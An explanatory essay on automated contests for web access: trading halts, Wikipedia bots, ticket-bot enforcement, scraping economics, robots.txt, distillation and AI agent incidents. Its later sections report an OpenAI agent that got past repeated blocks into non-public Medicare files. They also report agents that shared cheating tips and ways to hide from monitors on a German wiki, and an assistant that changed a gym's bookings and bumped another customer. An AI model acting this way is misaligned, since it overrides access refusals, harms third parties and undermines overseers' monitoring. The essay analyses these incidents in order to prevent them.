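An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which its price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares had no such safeguard, and some traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The market's fall was too small to trigger the market-wide halts introduced after the crash of 1987.

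Within about five weeks, US regulators approved five-minute trading pauses for any large company's shares whose price moved 10% in five minutes. From 2013, they replaced these with price bands that block trades too far from the recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. But on 24 August 2015, the new system halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many shares, and the halts made it harder to work out what the funds were worth.

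Circuit breakers limit the damage from a brief market disruption but do not change the race for speed. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batch auctions would help with both problems, because they would leave more orders in the market to absorb sudden sales and give computers time to process new information.

Trading on an exchange differs from scraping the web mainly because an exchange receives every order and can stop all its traders at once, while nobody can pause all scraping. A single site can still change the rules for its own sales. For example, a ticket seller could collect requests for a day and draw winners at random. This would remove the advantage of speed but make extra accounts more valuable, because each one would be another entry in the draw.

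### Wikipedia's maintenance bots

Wikipedia volunteers run bots, programs that fix links, correct formatting and remove vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined ten years of edits across 13 language editions and counted how often bots undid each other's changes. On the English edition, each bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average over the decade, while the average for people was three. Some pairs of bots went on undoing each other's work for years. A bot typically took about a month to respond, far longer than many people, because most bots work through pages in turn instead of watching for changes.

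The researchers concluded that even well-meaning bots could end up in "continuous disagreement". This surprised Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker, who had long studied Wikipedia's bots. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, they repeated the analysis with newer data and read the bots' edit summaries and related discussions. They found that the overwhelming majority of reverts between bots were routine work.

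When an editor renames a Wikipedia page, a bot updates the links to it. If another editor restores the old name, a second bot changes the links back. The edit history then shows one bot reverting another, though both worked correctly. In 2013, a bot called Addbot appeared to undo other bots' work on a huge scale. It was removing links between language editions because Wikipedia had moved them to a central database, a change the community had approved.

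Geiger and Halfaker make the better case, because a revert records what a bot did to a page but not whether its operator disagreed with anyone. Real conflicts occurred but were rare, and Wikipedia had people in place to deal with them. Operators must normally get approval before running a bot, every edit is public, and an administrator can block a bot that misbehaves.

Website owners and scrapers have no such arrangement. Their interests conflict, they hide their methods, and no administrator has authority over both. But the same measurement problem exists. A site's logs may show an agent failing a check and returning minutes later with a different browser. This could be deliberate evasion, or a user could have given up on one program and tried another.

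### Ticket bots

Popular concerts often sell out at prices well below what some fans would pay, so anyone who can buy many tickets quickly can resell them at a profit. Ticket sellers limit how many each customer may buy. In 2016, the United States passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which bans circumventing the technology that enforces these limits. It also bans selling tickets obtained that way if the seller took part in the circumvention or should have known about it.

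The first enforcement came more than four years later, in January 2021, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused three New York brokers of using bots, false accounts and hundreds of credit cards. The penalties came to $31 million, but the brokers could not pay, so the government suspended most of the amount and collected $3.7 million. According to one of the complaints, the defendants had already promised New York State not to use bots to get past security measures.

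The FTC brought its next case in August 2025, against Key Investment Group, a broker in Maryland. The National Consumers League, a campaign group, noted that this was only the second case in nearly a decade. PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics* reports Key's reply that it had used ordinary web browsers and that the FTC was applying a law against malicious software to legitimate businesses.

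Enforcement sped up in 2026. In July, a Georgia broker called Elite Events agreed to a $10.7 million penalty. It will pay $300,000, and will owe the rest only if it lied about its finances. The FTC alleged that it had employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets to more than 2,400 events. It used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert that limited each buyer to six. The average account bought fewer than four, so it would have looked like an ordinary fan's. Even a perfect bot detector would have missed purchases that people made by hand.

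In October, the government sued a far larger broker, REPS & Company of San Diego. Giacomazzo (2026) reports in *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* that the company had allegedly bought 18.5 million tickets since 2022 and made at least $120.8 million on high-demand shows. It allegedly bought 7,624 tickets for the Beyoncé concert, which works out to a profit of about $109 each. With that profit, a broker could pay someone for several hours to get a single ticket past a site's checks.

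If these allegations are true, resale continued on an enormous scale despite the ban. The ban may have deterred some brokers, but nobody has good figures for how many tickets bots would have bought without it. Ticketmaster says it blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025, but the company is defending itself in court, and one determined buyer can make thousands of attempts.

A weakness of the law is that the government can punish a broker only after somebody has linked the broker's accounts to one another, which the ticket seller is best placed to do. In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits and then earned more by reselling the same tickets. The companies deny this. *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026) reports their argument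 that the FTC is using the law against the businesses it was meant to protect. They also argue that a seller with no limits could not be liable, so the FTC's reading would encourage sellers to drop theirs.

*How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (Shearer, 2026) proposes banning resale above face value. Like a batch auction, this would remove the reward for winning the contest instead of trying to catch the winners. Fans who couldn't attend could still get their money back. Regulators could enforce the ban through a small number of resale sites, without finding every broker. Some sales would probably move to less visible places, but a broker with 18.5 million tickets would struggle to sell them there.

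Tickets differ from most web data because each one admits one person to one seat. Copying data doesn't use it up, so per-customer limits make less sense for data than for tickets, and there is often no resale to ban.

### What limited each contest

| Contest | What limited it | Who imposed the limit | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Loss of bank accounts, most effectively for pirated software | Brand owners, through card networks and banks | Usually under 30 days per account |
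| High-speed trading | Pauses limited crashes; nothing removed the reward for speed | Exchanges and regulators | Five seconds for the first pause, about five weeks for the first new rules |
| Wikipedia bots | Approval, public records and the power to block | Wikipedia's volunteers | Approval normally comes before a bot starts |
| Ticket bots | Purchase limits and lawsuits, with no clear reduction | Ticket sellers and the US government | More than four years to the first case |

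The limits that came quickly were all imposed by someone who could act on many participants at once without first identifying each one. They also needed a reason to act. Visa could fine banks that served counterfeiters, and those banks stood to lose more than they earned in fees. Exchanges feared another crash, but they earn money from the race for speed and have not restricted it. Most of the ticket brokers' income passes through resale sites, much as the spammers' income passed through their banks, but the sites take a fee on each ticket and have risked little by keeping the brokers as customers.

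## Who gains from the contest, and who pays for it?

Winning a contest over web access does not guarantee a profit, and third parties can profit whichever side wins. When a scraper copies an article from a news site that tries to keep scrapers out, its operator may have spent more than the article was worth. The publisher has failed to protect the article and still has to pay for bot detection. The firms that sold the scraping and detection services both earn money. Similarly, a ticket resale site collects its fee whether a fan or a broker reached the checkout first.

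### What scrapers pay

In *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026), TollBit reports that it bought top-tier subscriptions from commercial scraping services and tested them on 30 leading publishers' sites. Some scrapers retrieved full articles from behind paywalls. They failed completely in three cases, where the publisher's own server enforced the paywall. TollBit doesn't give an overall success rate. It also sells publishers a way to charge bots, so it benefits when blocking looks weak.

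Advanced services for getting past these defences charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents a page. The table applies that price to three hypothetical buyers.

| Buyer | Pages | Cost at the top price |
|---|---|---|
| Student writing a thesis | 5,000 | $112.50 |
| University research project | 1 million | $22,500 |
| Large AI company, in one year | 1 billion | $22.5 million |

TollBit estimates that a company with a consumer AI product probably spends tens of millions of dollars a year on such data, before legal fees. A large AI company can afford that, since Amazon reportedly pays about as much each year to license the New York Times alone. The student can afford enough pages for a thesis, but not a million. The gap between them is probably even wider than this, because a large company can negotiate a discount or build its own scrapers, and it has lawyers if a site objects.

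The top price, 2.25 cents a page, also improves the prospects for paid crawling. It is 45 times the roughly 0.05 cents a page that an operator pays people to solve CAPTCHAs. If a site is so hard to scrape that the operator faces the top price, paying the publisher one cent is cheaper. Few small sites are likely to be that hard to scrape.

Scraping companies argue that sites have closed off too much. In *The anti-ban arms race*, Philar (2026) compares the web to Texas cattle country after the invention of barbed wire. In 1884 the state made it a felony to cut a fence, but it also required anyone who fenced across a public road to put in a gate every three miles. Philar, who has spent nine years building a scraping product at Zyte, wants similar gates for AI agents and other automated visitors.

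The comparison is strongest for information the public has a claim to see, such as government records, and weaker for private sites, because their owners pay to serve every page. Zyte also gains from sites' defenses against scraping. According to Philar, simple tools handled most scraping jobs in 2016, whereas Zyte's system now has 10 to 100 times as many strategies to choose from. A shop that once wrote its own price-checking script therefore has more reason to hire Zyte.

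### Whom does robots.txt keep out?

Asking crawlers to stay away costs a site almost nothing. In September 2026, Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reported that, among 11,100 of the world's most popular sites, 12.7% refused at least one AI crawler by name and another 27.2% refused all bots without naming any AI crawler, for a total of 39.9%.

The total somewhat overstates how closed the web is, because a site that refuses one AI crawler may admit others. Sites refuse OpenAI's GPTBot by name more often than any other crawler, but only 8.4% do so. With general refusals included, the share closed to GPTBot is nearer 36%. Zyte also acknowledges that some of the general refusals may predate AI crawlers.

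Refusals are most common among sites whose product is text. Zyte found that 64% of newspaper sites refused an AI crawler by name, compared with 2–3% in transport and logistics. New companies mostly want AI systems to find them. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 startups and found that 3.2% refused a training crawler and 0.5% refused an AI search crawler. The researchers' company measures how visible businesses are in AI answers.

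Mehri and colleagues cite an experiment on which bots obey robots.txt. Kim and colleagues (2025) placed different versions of the file on their own servers and watched how bots that identified themselves responded. Compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the instructions became stricter. Zhao and Berman (2025) report in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* that AI-related crawlers were among the types that rarely checked the file at all.

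More recently, TollBit ran commercial scrapers against its own test server and found that none of them checked robots.txt first. In the first half of 2026, it also found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached pages that robots.txt had put off limits, as PPC Land reports. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* reports that one fetcher, ChatGPT-User, reached forbidden pages on roughly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a person asks for it, so OpenAI could argue that rules for crawlers don't apply.

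A robots.txt file keeps out only the crawlers that choose to obey it. Suppose a site gets a million automated requests a month, 600,000 of them from crawlers that respect robots.txt. If the site uses the file to refuse all bots, its automated load falls by 60%, but the remaining 400,000 requests all come from operators who ignore robots.txt. If an AI company that used to crawl the site openly now buys the same pages from a scraping service, the site loses part of that reduction and can no longer see who wants its content.

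Emmons describes a media company that began slowing training crawlers in July 2025. Most soon stopped visiting without trying to disguise themselves, although ByteDance's and Meta's took longer. Emmons argues that demand for the material then moves to evasive scrapers and to sites that republish it. That is plausible, but he gives no figures for evasive scraping at that company before and after the change, and Akamai sells protection against such scraping.

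### What happened to publishers that blocked AI crawlers?

Zhao and Berman studied 30 large news sites, 24 of which eventually refused AI crawlers in robots.txt, mostly from mid-2023. They compared the change in visits at each site that began blocking with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not yet blocked or never did. For example, if visits fell 10% at the first group and 3% at the second, they would attribute a drop of roughly 7 percentage points to blocking. This is valid only if visits to the two groups would have followed the same trend without blocking.

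The researchers used three sources of traffic data. Two estimate visits to each site. The third, Comscore, records browsing by a panel of US households, so it includes only human traffic. The table shows their results for the first six weeks, converted to percentages.

| Source | Estimated change in weekly visits | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
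| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, reported much larger losses of 23% in total traffic and 14% in human traffic. PPC Land attributes the difference to updated methods and to a switch from monthly to weekly visits.

Zhao and Berman checked several other explanations. The two groups' traffic had moved in parallel before the blocking, and a fall in visits did not predict that a site would soon block. When they assigned random blocking dates, the estimates centred near zero. Nineteen of the 24 sites changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time, and the other five made only minor changes.

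Even so, the result is fragile. Two of the three ranges include zero, and after about 20 weeks the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Only six of the 30 sites never blocked, so the comparison group shrank as more sites began blocking. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, the loss was clearest among the 50 largest. Sites ranked 101 to 500 showed a slight gain that was indistinguishable from zero.

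The researchers think AI answers mentioned the blocking publishers less often, so fewer people remembered to visit them directly. A 7% drop in visits seems large for this to explain, given how few readers AI systems were sending to news sites before May 2024, when the main analysis ends. Blocking a training crawler also can't remove articles from existing models, so an effect within six weeks would have to come from systems that search or fetch pages live. A later analysis by BuzzStream, a marketing software company, found that 70.6% of leading news sites that blocked ChatGPT's live fetcher still appeared in data on AI citations. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because blocking may still have made those sites appear less often.

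Another possibility is that some publishers tightened their paywalls or redesigned their sites at about the same time. Zhao and Berman looked for such changes in robots.txt, but many of them would not show up there. A small short-term loss from blocking is plausible for the largest publishers, but smaller sites have little reason to expect one.

Publishers that admit AI crawlers get little traffic in return. According to TollBit, visits by AI bots rose from one per 200 human visits at the start of 2025 to one per 31 by the end of the year. Over a similar period, the click-through rate from AI platforms to publishers without licensing deals fell from 0.8% to 0.27%. AI applications supplied 0.12% of referrals, compared with Google's 80.5%.

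Google also sends publishers fewer readers when it answers a question itself. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study of 68,879 Google searches in which people clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% when it didn't. Some of that gap may reflect the kinds of question that trigger a summary. In July 2025, publishers could opt out of the summaries only by leaving Google's search results too, a Columbia University researcher explained in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025).

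A publisher might still accept a short-term loss to improve its position in licensing talks, as Zhao and Berman suggest. That makes sense for a newspaper if an AI company would pay millions for its archive, but a local paper can suffer the same proportional loss and never get an offer.

### Sites and visitors with little leverage

Wikipedia gives its text away, so it gains nothing by keeping readers out, but it still has to pay for its servers. Bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, has risen 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. The foundation's network is built for people, who tend to want the same popular pages, so nearby servers can often send stored copies. Crawlers request far more of the obscure pages, which the main data centres have to supply at greater expense. They also crawl the foundation's bug tracker and code-review site, which few readers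 visit.

According to *Mining the commons*, scraper bots account for 65% of Wikimedia's most resource-intensive traffic. The foundation now sells high-volume access to companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The article accepts that this could simply be a way to recover costs, but argues that it comes uncomfortably close to enclosure, the fencing off of shared land for private gain. Anyone may still reuse Wikipedia's text for free, so the companies are mainly paying for delivery. The objection would be much stronger if free access got worse while paid access improved.

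Wikimedia can at least meet with Microsoft, but a small open-source project usually has no product to license and no one to negotiate. Its volunteers lose time they would have spent on the software, and its users wait through anti-bot checks like the ones on the Linux kernel's site.

The dispute harms web archives and researchers, who have little part in it. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of the sites it checked refuse Common Crawl's crawler, more than refuse GPTBot. The refusals are understandable because AI companies train on Common Crawl's collection. But academics use the same collection because they can't afford to crawl the web themselves, and each refusal leaves a gap in it. Zhao and Berman noticed that three News Corp sites added entries for archival crawlers around the time they refused AI crawlers.

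The losses are concentrated in the best sources. *terms.txt* describes an audit of the websites behind widely used training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, new robots.txt restrictions covered more than 5% of all the text, but more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. A researcher who obeys robots.txt is left with older and less well maintained material, while a company that hires scrapers can still get the rest.

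Visitors lose time and access. Searles and colleagues estimated that reCAPTCHA had taken up 819 million hours of people's time, and most of those hours came from people who had nothing to do with scraping. The total doesn't show the heavier burden on people whose screen readers resemble automation, and site operators who count only successful visits won't notice the people they shut out.

### Companies that supply the two sides

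Defence is expensive to build. Google says SearchGuard, the system it uses to protect its search results, took tens of thousands of person-hours and millions of dollars to build, and that SerpApi got around it anyway. Few publishers could attempt anything similar. A supplier such as Cloudflare can spread the cost over millions of sites, which gives small sites a much better defence than they could build themselves.

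Cloudflare is in an unusual position because it serves both AI companies and many of the sites they crawl. In December 2024 it introduced Robotcop, which turns a site's robots.txt requests into rules that Cloudflare's network enforces. Because compliance with robots.txt is voluntary and crawlers had ignored it, the tool gave sites a reason to use Cloudflare.

On the scraping side, TollBit examined nearly 40 vendors. Customers can switch when one vendor's scraper stops working, which limits what each vendor can charge. Better defences help the vendors as a group by making home-made scrapers less useful, and better scrapers help to sell defences. This does not show that suppliers prolong the contest on purpose. Customers would leave a blocking company whose product visibly failed. Cloudflare and TollBit would both earn fees if sites and AI companies agreed on paid access, and a settlement with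 the payments going through them may be their best outcome.

TollBit says neither publishers nor AI companies get much from the present arrangement. The claim is convincing for publishers without licences, but AI companies at least get the text, and tens of millions of dollars may be a modest price for something their products depend on.

### When AI companies are copied

AI companies have become defenders too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of mass querying its model Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic alleged that the three laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges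 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named the same three laboratories and three more in a joint advisory on distillation. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported that a campaign against the company's own models had begun by early July.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic. They pointed out that US AI companies defend their own data collection as fair use, and that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic's complaint that rivals can imitate its models "for a fraction of the development time and cost" also resembles what publishers say about AI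 companies.

The two cases differ in how the copying happened. Claude users need an account and must accept its terms, and Anthropic alleges that the laboratories used fake accounts and evaded its ban on use in China. A crawler can read a public article without deceiving anyone. This difference matters in law, but it helps AI companies less when their suppliers disguise scrapers as people or take articles from behind paywalls.

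Anthropic also has far better means of defence than most websites. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The company measured this itself, and the figure might not include harvesting that it fails to detect. One of its methods makes the copied material less valuable, as decoy pages are meant to do. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

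Unlike most scrapers, the distillers were paying customers. Anthropic said publicly that turning them away had cost it meaningful revenue, as their usage ran to trillions of tokens. It urged other companies to build similar defences because distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model. Legitimate customers also bear some of the cost. Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1%, but since 24 September it has charged for requests that its safeguards block, so customers pay even when a request is blocked by mistake.

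## What goes wrong when no person is watching?

An Anthropic customer who pays for a wrongly blocked request can see the charge and complain to the company. Other people affected by these contests found out late or had nobody to complain to. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system without permission, and the government heard about it almost three months later. That spring and summer, other OpenAI agents filled a dormant German wiki with messages to one another while a moderator deleted pages. Automated defences have also gone wrong when nobody was watching, and many of the people they block never learn why.

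### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and publishes spending figures through an online portal. On 18 June, OpenAI's research team used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. In *Press conference* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent ran into repeated blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". He said it tried other ways to get the information, reached both public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

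Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. According to the article, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

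The direct harm seems to have been small. Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics and said there was no evidence that the agent had affected any individual. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no sign that the agent had accessed personal information, deleted data or kept its access. But investigations were still under way when Albanese spoke, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident had potentially compromised three other government systems. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, confirms that its models accessed more than one government website without authorisation.

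Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, but it treated a refusal as one more obstacle to finding the answer. A person looking up health spending might also try a second page or ask the agency for the missing figures. Most would stop well before opening files that the agency had not published, because they would know that the files belonged to someone else and that they could get into trouble. Developers have to give an agent an equivalent reason to stop, through its training, its instructions or the limits of the system it runs on.

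OpenAI also wasn't effectively monitoring its agent in real time. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review followed a July breach in which OpenAI's agents got into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported in October that OpenAI had been similarly slow with two further incidents it labelled "critical", taking months to discover or disclose them.

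| Stage of the Medicare case | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI told Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From then until the government told the public | 10 to 24 September | 14 |

The first delay may have been somewhat shorter, and the second longer, because 12 August is only the latest date by which OpenAI knew.

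When OpenAI did give notice, it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Albanese objected to the method as well as the delay. The email presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", which is what such an inbox normally receives from outside researchers, but it is much less usual for the sender's own software to have already exploited the flaw. Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government's procedures added to it.

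### A volunteer and 13,000 edits

DseWiki is a German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says that people had edited it only about 20 times in the ten years before the agents arrived. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, used its edit history to reconstruct what happened next. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises their timeline:

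- **11 May:** Agents make a few test edits.
- **24 May:** They start posting collections of links.
- **2 June:** A moderator notices the spam and cleans it up.
- **16 June:** Activity surges, and agents make about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **19 June:** Agents detect that someone is deleting pages. One posts a warning, and they begin making backup copies.
- **22 June:** The edits stop, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

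The agents were working on web research tasks set by OpenAI. Their messages suggest that the tasks had a time limit, and they left one another answers to save time. They also shared tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The wiki used to get two edits a year. Nolan puts the number of edits by agents at more than 15,000, while SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts.

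Deleting spam by hand usually works on a small wiki because the spammer has little reason to come back. Here, each deletion prompted more copies. If the moderator took 30 seconds to undo each edit, undoing that one week's edits would have taken 108 hours. The agents could easily continue through the night, while the moderator presumably had other things to do.

It was also unclear whom the moderator could contact. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anybody can choose such a name. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers infer that employees found the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at the company knew about the wiki in June. But OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the episode until 5 September (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026),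 the day after the researchers published their findings.

OpenAI said that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing incidents of this kind, and wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" in a post quoted by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. A company doesn't need an industry standard to write to the owner of a wiki that its agents have filled with thousands of messages, though it is less clear which failures in internal tests the public needs to hear about.

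### A place in a gym class

The same problems can occur when one person uses one assistant for an errand. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system without approval. It did this to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

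ASD (2026) calls this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. The user wanted a place in a class and presumably didn't want to take someone else's. The gym's software was also partly at fault, because it let a customer's assistant change another customer's booking. ASD therefore advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, and businesses to check their software for such weaknesses.

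The person who lost the place had no part in this and had not chosen to use an AI assistant. Without the news report, they might have assumed the gym had made a mistake.

### When the defences run unattended

Defensive agents can harm outsiders in a similar way. In early 2025, The Register reported that Cloudflare's checks were shutting users of Pale Moon and other small browsers out of many websites. These users were not Cloudflare's customers, so they had no support line and raised the problem on its public forum. Complaining to each site wouldn't have helped much either, because most owners had switched on a service that did not recognise Pale Moon and had never decided to refuse it themselves.

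A wrongly blocked visitor often can't tell whether the block came from the site's owner, a supplier's default setting or a model that changed overnight. Gundelach and colleagues found that block rates vary widely by supplier, so many owners probably couldn't explain their own site's refusals. Walmart's systems kept interrupting Meta's shopping agent after Walmart had agreed to admit it. If a company that size can't immediately make its defences follow its own policy, a stranger with an unusual browser has little chance of getting an exception.

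On 18 November 2025, a failure in Cloudflare's bot detection disrupted a large part of the web, and visitors to many sites saw error messages. According to the company, its software automatically produced a new file every five minutes listing the traits that its machine-learning model used to score visitors, and sent the file to machines across its network. A change to a database's permissions doubled the file's size. The program that read the file crashed because the number of traits exceeded its fixed limit.

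Some customers were still on an older version of the program, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero. Their owners had not changed any rules, but sites that blocked low scores now turned away people as well as bots. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. They later stopped the automatic updates and restored an earlier file, and traffic was largely back to normal about three hours after the trouble began.

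Millions of people noticed the failure, so Cloudflare had to explain it, and it published a detailed account the same day. A wrong block that affects one person in ten thousand gets no such investigation. Even if someone did investigate, the block might be hard to explain, because a model's score combines many traits and the model may have changed since. If the supplier's software also creates temporary rules, as Cloudflare plans for its Adaptive Intelligence engine, a rule that blocked a visitor on Monday may be gone by Tuesday. Unless the supplier keeps a record of old rules and model versions, nobody will be able to reconstruct the decision.

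### Two systems can escalate while both follow instructions

In each case so far, a system did something its owner would not have approved. But two automated systems can also cause trouble together when each does exactly what its owner asked. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lewis Hammond and colleagues argue that testing AI systems one at a time is not enough, because some failures appear only when systems interact.

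They divide these failures into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when systems have compatible goals but fail to work together, as Walmart's defences and Meta's agent did. Conflict occurs when their goals differ, as a shop's and a scraper's do. Collusion occurs when systems cooperate in ways people don't want. For example, the agents on DseWiki passed one another the answers to tasks that OpenAI was using to test them.

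The report also describes several conditions that make such failures more likely. One is feedback, where each system's reaction changes the conditions to which the other reacts. In a well-known 2011 case, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to be cheaper, while the other's set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, and one copy reached $23.7 million before the first seller's price fell back to about $106.

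Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price, and anyone who checked only one program would have found it working correctly. Together, the rules made each round of reactions larger than the last, which is also what makes arms races unstable in Richardson's model.

The same thing could happen between a website's defences and the agents that visit it. Suppose that 10,000 customers an hour send AI assistants to a shop, and each assistant tries up to six times before giving up. The shop's detector wrongly refuses 10% of requests. To protect the server, if requests exceed 12,000 in an hour, a rule raises the share refused to 50% for the next hour. If they exceed 18,000, it raises the share to 90%. In the second hour, 1,000 extra customers arrive.

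| Hour | Customers | Share of requests refused | Total requests | Customers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 11,111 | nearly all |
| 2 | 11,000 | 10% | 12,222 | nearly all |
| 3 | 10,000 | 50% | 19,688 | 98% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 90% | 46,856 | 47% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 90% | 46,856 | 47% |

The number of customers returns to normal in the third hour, but the shop does not recover, because the extra refusals cause more attempts, which keep the strict rule in force. By the fourth hour, the shop turns away over half its customers and receives more than four times as many requests as at the start, so its logs would look as if it were under attack.

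The figures are invented and assume that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before. A real shop would probably have gentler rules, and many programs wait longer after each failure. But neither side in the example is hostile or has broken an instruction. The shop's developers would have needed to know how the assistants respond to a refusal, and the assistants' developers would have needed to know how the shop responds to load.

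### Stopping at a refusal

If every assistant in the example gave up after one refusal, the shop would receive 11,000 requests in the second hour and the strict rule would never apply. An agent that stopped at the first block would also not have reached any non-public file on the Medicare portal.

The drawback is that many refusals are mistakes. In the example, 1,000 of the 10,000 customers would go unserved every hour because the detector misjudged their assistants. A rule against all retries would also make agents useless whenever a server had a brief fault. The web already has separate response codes for "forbidden" and "too many requests", and the second can include a time to try again. An agent could stop when it is forbidden and wait when it has made too many requests.

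That depends on sites using the codes properly. Some send a general error for everything, and a site that serves decoy pages deliberately hides its refusal. The rule would therefore work best alongside Pattison and colleagues' transparency principle, under which sites disclose which agents they block and why. After a clear refusal, an agent could still look for the same facts in another public source or ask its user what to do, but it should not look for another way into the same system.

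Evasive scrapers won't follow such a rule, since their operators pay for them to get past refusals. The rule could still prevent cases like the Medicare breach, where the developer didn't want its agent to get in. But a written instruction may not be enough. If a developer scores its agents only on whether they find the answer, training will favour agents that keep trying after a refusal. The scoring has to count getting past a refusal as a failure, even when the answer is right.

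### Someone to contact

Signed identities would have given the wiki's moderator a reliable name, which the account names did not. But a name is useful only if someone at the company answers. An agent's operator could publish an address for urgent complaints, with staff who can stop the agent. In DseWiki's case, one message on 2 June could then have prevented the surge two weeks later.

One objection is that people would misuse such an address. A shop could report a rival's lawful price-comparison agent as abusive, and the operator would have to decide which complaints to believe. A reasonable compromise is to pause the agent only on the complainant's site while someone checks the complaint, since this would affect nobody except that site and the agent's users.

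Sites need a contact too. The Medicare email shows that a published address is of little use if staff check it only once a day. A large agency can check more often, but the owner of a dormant wiki can't be expected to watch an inbox, so most of the duty should fall on the company that runs the agents.

### Reporting deadlines

US law did not require OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". The European Union's AI Act does require companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The deadlines Nolan gives, 15 days or two for the most severe incidents, come from a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI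 had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

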